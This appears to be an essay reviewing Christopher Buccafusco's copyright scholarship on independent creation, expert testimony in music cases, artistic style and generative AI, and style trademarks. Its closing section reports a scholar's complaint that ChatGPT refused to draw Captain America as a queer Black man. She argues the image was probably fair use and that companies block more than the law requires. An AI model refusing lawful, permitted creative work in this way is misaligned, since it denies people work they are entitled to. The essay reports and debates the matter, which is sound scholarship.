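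If nobody can reliably tell whether a work is original or copied, a lot depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt, and Buccafusco argues that plaintiffs do. The Copyright Office registers more than half a million works a year, most of them after very little examination, yet registration creates a presumption that the plaintiff's work is original. A defendant who registered her own song gets no such presumption. She also has to explain the similarity once the plaintiff shows that she probably had access to his work, and the internet has made access easy to allege. For example, a Florida rapper sued Childish Gambino over "This Is America" when the rapper's own song had 335 views on YouTube.

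The singer Michael Bolton lost a copyright case to the Isley Brothers over a song called "Love Is a Wonderful Thing". The Copyright Office had registered 85 songs with that title before the Isleys' song, but the court never seriously considered whether the Isleys had copied one of them. Buccafusco has found no case in which a defendant proved that the plaintiff had copied subconsciously. When a clothing salesman sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love", they escaped liability partly because they had taped themselves composing it. The tape could not show what Barry Gibb subconsciously remembered, and poorer musicians seldom have such a recording. These are a few well-known cases, and Buccafusco doesn't measure how often juries get copying wrong. But the one-sided presumption is a matter of law, and it is hard to see a good reason for it.

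His milder remedy is to treat both sides alike. Courts could give registered defendants the same presumption, or let defendants argue that the plaintiff had subconsciously copied something older. He also considers requiring proof of conscious copying but rejects this as unworkable, because such copying would be very hard to prove against a defendant who denied it.

He would prefer to abandon independent creation altogether. Courts would consider only whether the plaintiff's work differs enough from earlier ones to deserve copyright, and whether the defendant's work is too similar to it. Fair use would remain a defence. Two songwriters sued Taylor Swift over a line about players who play and haters who hate. Under this approach, Swift would win because others had used those words before, and no one would need to work out where either side got them. The change might also make juries fairer.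 In an experiment by Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, people who learned that a defendant had copied seemed to require less similarity before finding infringement. But the Supreme Court treats originality as a constitutional requirement, so the change would require it to reconsider its own decisions.

### Base rates

In music copyright cases, courts have to decide whether the defendant copied the plaintiff's song, and plaintiffs often hire a musicologist to testify that the two songs are too alike for coincidence. In "Of Bass Notes and Base Rates" (2023), Buccafusco and Tushnet argue that no musicologist is in a position to say this. They compare such testimony to screening a whole population for a rare disease. Even when the test is very accurate, most people who test positive may be healthy, because healthy people so greatly outnumber sick ones.

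The same arithmetic applies to songs. Let *c* be the share of later songs whose writers copied the earlier one, *s* the share of copied songs that an expert would find strikingly similar, and *f* the share of uncopied songs that the expert would also find strikingly similar. Then:

chance that a strikingly similar song is a copy = *cs* ÷ (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

The figures below are invented. They are for 1,000 pairs of songs, judged by an expert who finds striking similarity in 90% of the pairs that involve copying and 5% of the others.

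| | 20 songs copied | 200 songs copied |
|---|---|---|
| Copied and strikingly similar | 18 | 180 |
| Not copied but strikingly similar | 49 | 40 |
| Chance that a strikingly similar song is a copy | 27% | 82% |

The expert is equally good in both columns, but in the first column she is usually wrong when she infers copying. In remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), Tushnet points out that nobody knows how often songs resemble each other or how often copying is the reason. She and Buccafusco would therefore let experts describe similarities but not say how likely it is that copying caused them.

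In one of several suits over Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud", the musicologist Walter Everett searched more than 6,000 songs from 1955 to 1975. He found only a handful with the features he considered most distinctive in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On", and concluded that Sheeran had knowingly infringed. If the handful was three, or one song in 2,000, a million earlier songs would include about 500 with the same features, and the owner of any of them could have hired an expert to accuse Sheeran. The sample also ended almost forty years before Sheeran's song came out. When a related suit reached trial in New York in 2023, his lawyers argued that the shared chords were common building blocks of pop, and the jury found for him.

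David Fagundes, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2023, suggests that AI could learn from millions of tracks how often such similarities occur naturally. That would help estimate *f* but not *c*, because recordings aren't reliably labeled to show which ones were copied.

### The case for keeping the doctrine

Jurors can consider evidence of access as well as similarity. Balganesh and Menell (2022) argue in *Proving Copying* that the two are much stronger together than apart, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. In the formula above, proof that a songwriter knew the earlier song raises *c*, so the same similarity counts for more. Some similarities also leave very little doubt about copying. In one case, the plaintiff's model head for hairdressers had a second hairline by mistake, and so did the defendant's. Buccafusco acknowledges that courts have to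 make uncertain judgements about people's mental states in many other areas of law.

A better reason to keep the doctrine is that it protects people who had no way of knowing about the earlier work. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argue that without it, authors would have to search for everything that might resemble their own work. That search would be hopeless for a songwriter, because musicians upload about 100,000 songs to streaming services every day. Buccafusco replies that many defendants admit to copying, and that innocent ones would usually lose anyway because access is so easy to prove.

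This reply is in tension with the article he wrote with Tushnet. If similar songs often arise by coincidence, abolishing the defence would make more innocent people liable. His proposal would spare them when the shared feature is common, like Sheeran's chords, because a plaintiff could not claim it. But if two strangers wrote the same unusual melody, the second would owe damages for a song she had never heard, however careful she had been. His milder remedy, combined with the limit on expert testimony, would address much of the unfairness he describes without making her liable.

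## Artistic style and generative AI

A picture can imitate an artist's style without copying any particular work. After OpenAI improved the image tools in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in spring 2025, users posted large numbers of photographs of themselves redrawn in the style of films by Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company.

In *Copyrighting Style* (2025), Buccafusco considers who should win if an artist sues someone for imitating her style. He imagines a young painter, Leo, who spends countless hours learning how an established painter, Frida, renders shadows, trees and sunsets. Leo then paints his home town in Oregon, which Frida has never seen, in her style. In a second version, Leo has an AI system make the picture. In both versions he sells it as his own work, not Frida's, so he deceives nobody. Buccafusco thinks that Leo should win both times, but that current copyright law gives courts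 no coherent way to reach that result.

### Why courts disagree about style

Courts have treated this as a question about the idea/expression distinction, and by Buccafusco's count they have split about evenly. Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover that shows a few Manhattan blocks in detail and the rest of the world shrunk behind them. When Columbia Pictures put a similar drawing on the poster for *Moscow on the Hudson*, Steinberg sued and won in 1987. The judge called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". Another court that year treated the rapid editing and close-ups in a series of commercials the same way.

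The opposing cases go back to 1879, when the Supreme Court remarked that someone who writes a book on perspective drawing owns the book but not the method. In 1972, a court said that Picasso could own his portrait of three women, but anyone else could paint three women in a Cubist manner. In 2016, an artist lost to Starbucks because what she called the "core" of her work was a set of methods, such as overlapping coloured rays. In 2025, when authors complained that Meta's Llama model could mimic their writing, Judge Vince Chhabria answered that style is not copyrightable.

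Buccafusco thinks both sets of judges are right. The Impressionists built shadows out of complementary colours instead of black, and laid wet paint over wet. Lawyers would normally call these choices about how to show a river or a cathedral expression. But a painter who held the copyright in them could keep everyone else from painting as an Impressionist until it expired. There are endless gradations between a particular brushstroke and a general technique, and he sees no principled place to draw the line.

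Buccafusco thinks some of the cases contain a mistake that is easier to fix. People usually recognise a style across many works, but the copyright statute gives rights in each work separately. A painter who makes six pictures should have the same rights in them as six painters who make one each would have in total, with no additional right covering the group. Otherwise it becomes unclear who owns what. In 1995 a court let MGM rely on the style of sixteen James Bond films, although MGM did not own two other Bond films, at least one of which was much like the rest.

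In the litigation over Andy Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince, an appeals court refused to give a famous artist more freedom to copy just because everyone recognises his style. Buccafusco would apply the same principle to famous plaintiffs, who would get no extra protection for being recognisable. This is the strongest part of his article because it follows from what the statute protects. It rules out any claim to a style as such, but it doesn't settle how far the copyright in a single picture extends.

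### Form and subject together

Buccafusco draws on the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in a 1975 essay against the common view that subject is what an artist says and style is how she says it. Goodman pointed out that two historians can differ in style because one writes about wars and the other about social change. In an interview for Duke Law's *Professor Chris Buccafusco proposes a new way to evaluate style infringement claims* (2025), Buccafusco gave the example of Monet, whom people associate with water lilies and Rouen Cathedral as well as with dabs of paint.

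Buccafusco reasons that if style is partly a matter of subject, so is the work. He calls the copyrighted work an authorial symbol, the union of its formal features (such as line, colour and framing) with what it depicts. On this view, a defendant infringes only if her work is substantially similar in both. The author therefore has no rights in the subject itself. Buccafusco thinks a photographer who sued Nike over a picture of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basket rightly lost, because Nike's own picture of Jordan used a different angle, lighting and framing.

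Goodman supports less of this argument than it may seem. He was explaining how people connect a work with an artist, a period or a school, and someone could accept his whole account and still think that copying a picture's manner is enough to infringe. The argument depends mainly on a policy judgement that no artist should control every subject to which her manner might be applied, which Buccafusco could defend without any theory of symbols. Goodman is more useful for his distinction between the features a painting literally has, such as heavy lines, and those it has only metaphorically, such as gloom. Buccafusco wants courts to compare the literal features and avoid judging how two works "feel".

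Most copyright scholars dislike the case he uses as legal precedent. McDonald's had discussed licensing characters from the children's programme *H.R. Pufnstuf*, made by Sid and Marty Krofft. The talks failed, and McDonald's hired designers, some of them the Kroffts' former employees, who produced Mayor McCheese and the rest of McDonaldland. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled for the Kroffts. The court required similarity in the works' general ideas as well as in their expression, so a statue of a horse could not infringe the copyright in a statue of a nude.

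Buccafusco keeps the requirement but disagrees with the result. He considers Pufnstuf, a giant lizard, and Mayor McCheese, a man with a cheeseburger for a head, at least as different as the nude and the horse. McDonald's had conceded that it copied the Kroffts' idea, which it described as a fantasy land full of fanciful characters. Buccafusco thinks this concession was probably a mistake.

The rule gives these results in his main examples:

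| Later work | Earlier work | Same form? | Same subject? | Infringes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moscow on the Hudson* poster | Steinberg's New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington in Steinberg's style | Steinberg's New York | Yes | No | No |
| Nike's photograph of Jordan | Earlier photograph of Jordan | No | Yes | No |
| AI image of Snoop Dogg in Basquiat's style | Any Basquiat painting | Perhaps | No | No |
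| AI image of Fab 5 Freddy in Basquiat's style | Basquiat's portrait of him | Perhaps | Yes | Only if the form matches |

As far as anyone knows, Jean-Michel Basquiat never painted the rapper Snoop Dogg, so none of his paintings has the same subject as the AI image. He did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a court would have to compare that portrait with the AI image feature by feature.

Buccafusco's rule would also help satirists. Courts have been more willing to excuse parody, which makes fun of the work it copies, than satire, which borrows a work to make fun of something else. In 1997 the publisher of a book about the O.J. Simpson trial in the style of Dr. Seuss lost in court for that reason. Under Buccafusco's rule, a satirist who borrowed only the rhymes and the cartoonish drawing wouldn't need an excuse, because Seuss never wrote about Simpson. He acknowledges that some pictures in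 the Simpson book may have copied more than that.

### How broad is a subject?

Buccafusco presented the idea at a conference in August 2024, and *IPSC Closing Plenary* (Tushnet, 2024) records the discussion. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, asked why Monet's subject was lilies and not flowers. If the subject is flowers, Monet's copyright extends to violets and roses. Buccafusco conceded that his approach created a second problem of choosing the right level of generality, in addition to the existing one, but thought courts might handle the two better by considering form and subject separately.

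That may be true of Monet, but it is less convincing for the cases that matter most to the argument. The judge in Steinberg's case thought the drawing's idea was a self-centred, short-sighted map of the world, and a Steinberg-style drawing of Washington has the same idea. It avoids infringement only if the original's subject is described as New York. According to Tushnet's notes, Buccafusco found drawings of other cities hard in 2024. By 2025 he had decided that they don't infringe, but his article gives no general method for choosing the description. The same problem arises with Pufnstuf and McCheese, who are a lizard and a cheeseburger but are also both mayors with enormous heads who preside over a magical land.

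Abstract art may have no subject to describe, in which case Buccafusco thinks courts should compare form alone. This works well enough for Kandinsky and Pollock, whose paintings look nothing alike. But someone who imitates Basquiat can avoid liability by choosing a new sitter, while someone who imitates Pollock can avoid it only if the drips fall differently. Abstract painters could therefore end up with more protection for their style than portraitists have. Buccafusco leaves open the difficult question of how broad the copyright in a Pollock should be. Cubism falls awkwardly between abstract and representational art because it is often hard to tell what a Cubist picture depicts, and in 2024 he wondered whether Braque could have sued Picasso.

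Buccafusco treats music as an easier case. In his account, a song's copyright covers its particular combination of melody, rhythm and lyrics, and courts should keep to those. The songs on Taylor Swift's *Evermore* share a style, but if different people owned them, none would infringe another.

Tushnet suspected that the theory would have trouble with derivative works, adaptations such as films of novels, which the law reserves to the copyright owner. An adaptation may keep a work's content while changing much of its form. Buccafusco counts character and pacing among a novel's formal features, so a faithful film could still infringe. Cases involving sculpture are harder for him to explain. He agrees with the 1977 court that a painting of a nude would not infringe a statue of one, but in 1992 another appeals court held Jeff Koons liable for turning a photograph of a couple with puppies into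 a sculpture. His article says only that the broad right over adaptations, which lets J.K. Rowling control new Harry Potter stories, should not extend to style.

In earlier work, Tushnet proposed limiting copyright in images to exact duplication. Buccafusco calls this elegant but unlikely to persuade courts. Her rule would be easier to apply than the one he proposes.

Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at Wisconsin, is more cautious. In *Elements of Style*, which Buccafusco quotes several times, Sobel describes the law without proposing to change it. He argues that "style" can mean something generic, such as anime, which nobody owns, or something much more particular, which may well fall within an artist's copyright. The slogan that nobody can copyright a style is therefore true only in the first sense, and he worries that it gives AI users a false sense of security. Both men agree that the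 idea/expression distinction doesn't resolve the matter. But Buccafusco would make a new subject a reliable defence, whereas on Sobel's account an AI user still has to worry about how much particular detail the system has reproduced.

### The harm to artists

Many artists object to imitation on this scale whatever the subject. Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist, was unhappy to find that his name had become a more popular prompt than Picasso's. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026), in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, sets out the complaint. Buyers who can get plenty of similar pictures may stop paying for the originals. They may also associate an artist with images whose subjects she finds repugnant. If she can't control any of this, she has less reason to develop a style.

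Buccafusco acknowledged to Duke Law that for most of history imitation helped an artist become known, but that people now copy and share "on a mass scale". He argues that artists still have claims against anyone who sells the same subject in the same manner, and can keep applying their style to new subjects and owning the results. He sees even less reason to give the estates of dead artists a monopoly, because dead artists won't paint anything new.

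This answer works better for Basquiat's estate than for Rutkowski. A working illustrator earns much of her living by making new pictures. If a customer has AI make a new scene in her manner instead of hiring her, she loses a sale that Buccafusco's rule doesn't protect. In 2024, Felix Wu of Cardozo asked whether it should matter if AI lookalikes replace the original artists' work. Buccafusco replied that a film poster doesn't plausibly compete with a Steinberg, which is true but doesn't address pictures that do compete. Sprigman, on the same panel, answered more directly that if two works compete because of features that copyright doesn't protect, the competition shouldn't count. That is consistent, but it assumes that copyright protects the right features. "Copyrighting Style" offers no evidence on whether imitation lowers artists' incomes enough to discourage new work.

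### Style as a trademark

Trademark law seems to suit these claims better because it deals with fame and a recognisable look across many products, which Buccafusco wants to keep out of copyright. In *Style Marks*, a February 2026 draft due in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in 2027, Buccafusco and Mazzurco argue that a style can be a trademark. They define a style mark as a set of aesthetic features that the public has come to associate with only one artist or company.

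They expect the vast majority of such claims to fail, and think they should, since trademark law exists to prevent confusion among buyers and keep competition fair. But they worry about how long the claims take to fail, because judges have no clear way to dismiss weak ones early and must work through one multi-factor test after another. A defendant with a good case may still have to pay for that litigation, which discourages people from making lawful work.

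They therefore propose two rules for screening out claims at the start. Under the first, an artist could claim a style as a mark only for products other than art. Under the second, nobody could bring a style claim against a defendant whose product or service is artistic.

Suppose a tea company has for years decorated its tins in an unusual drawing style by which shoppers recognize the brand, and a rival starts selling tea in tins that look the same. The company's claim satisfies both rules because both companies use the style to sell tea. The company would still have to prove that shoppers connect the style with it alone and that the rival's tins are likely to confuse them. Now suppose Studio Ghibli sues someone who sells AI-made family portraits in the style of its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki. The claim fails under both rules because Ghibli uses the style for films and the defendant is selling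 pictures.

The rules save time only if a judge can quickly tell what counts as art. Buccafusco and Mazzurco mention polka-dotted mugs on Etsy in the style of the artist Yayoi Kusama. Mugs are household products, but people buy these for the picture on them, and a court could spend a long time deciding whether to treat them as household products or as art.

In *The New Art Forgers*, Katrina Geddes, a law professor at Ohio State, suggests making more use of trademark law to protect artists when people attribute poor or offensive AI works to them. It would substitute for the right to credit that American authors lack. She argues that an author's name, like a brand, rewards good work and helps buyers know what they are getting.

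Much of this is compatible with "Style Marks". A seller who puts Kusama's name on an AI picture is lying about who made it, and an artist can object to that without claiming to own polka dots. The proposals differ when a picture has no false label but viewers assume from its look that the artist made it. Buccafusco and Mazzurco would reject a style claim there even if some people were confused. They accept that confusion to keep artists free to borrow from each other, and an artist offended by a picture that appears to be hers may think they strike the wrong balance.

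### Training, licensing and blocked requests

"Copyrighting Style" leaves aside the separate question of whether companies may copy works to train AI systems, which is mostly a matter of fair use. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on that question in 2025, though he thought the defence could fail if authors had evidence that competing AI works were flooding the market. Getty Images and a group of artists sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in early 2023, and both suits were still unresolved when Buccafusco wrote. In June 2026, the parties in the film studios' case against Midjourney were still disputing evidence.

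Buccafusco has come closest to discussing AI training in two short reviews of other people's work. The first, for Jotwell in June 2025, covers Sobel's essay *Copyright Accelerationism*. Most copyright scholars have defended AI training as fair use, out of a habit of resisting the entertainment industry's demands. Sobel predicts that a win for the AI companies would help only them, and that a person who downloaded a pirated Beatles album to learn songwriting would still lose in court. Sobel would rather apply copyright law fully to AI, until the companies' backers have to lobby for looser rules for everyone.

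Those are Sobel's views, and Buccafusco mostly just reports them. But he endorses the attempt, and thinks that all IP scholars should read the essay and that the field needs more provocation of this kind. He also notes that Sobel says little about which rules should change or how the politics would work. This gap is serious because AI companies that can afford licences might buy them and leave the law as it is for everyone else.

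Buccafusco takes a firmer position in the second review, which Jotwell published in July 2026. Geddes had asked ChatGPT for a picture of Captain America as a queer Black man from Brooklyn, and it refused, citing its rules against certain copyrighted characters. She thinks the picture would probably have been fair use and that cautious companies are blocking more than the law requires. Buccafusco's rule about style would not have helped her, because she wanted the character itself.

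He calls Geddes's argument important and adds that AI is meaningfully less valuable as a creative tool if people can't use it to make works like 2 Live Crew's rude version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which the Supreme Court treated as a parody. He also warns that demands to stop models from memorising works may burden lawful speech. He accepts Geddes's caveat that some refusals have nothing to do with copyright. If ChatGPT had refused her request because of limits on sexual material, changing copyright law would make no difference.

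Buccafusco has not taken a side on licensing. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory, argues that deals between AI companies and copyright owners may be the best arrangement available, even if they lead to some blocking, because the alternative is enormous liability. Buccafusco says Sag may be right, and credits Geddes with showing what the public would lose.
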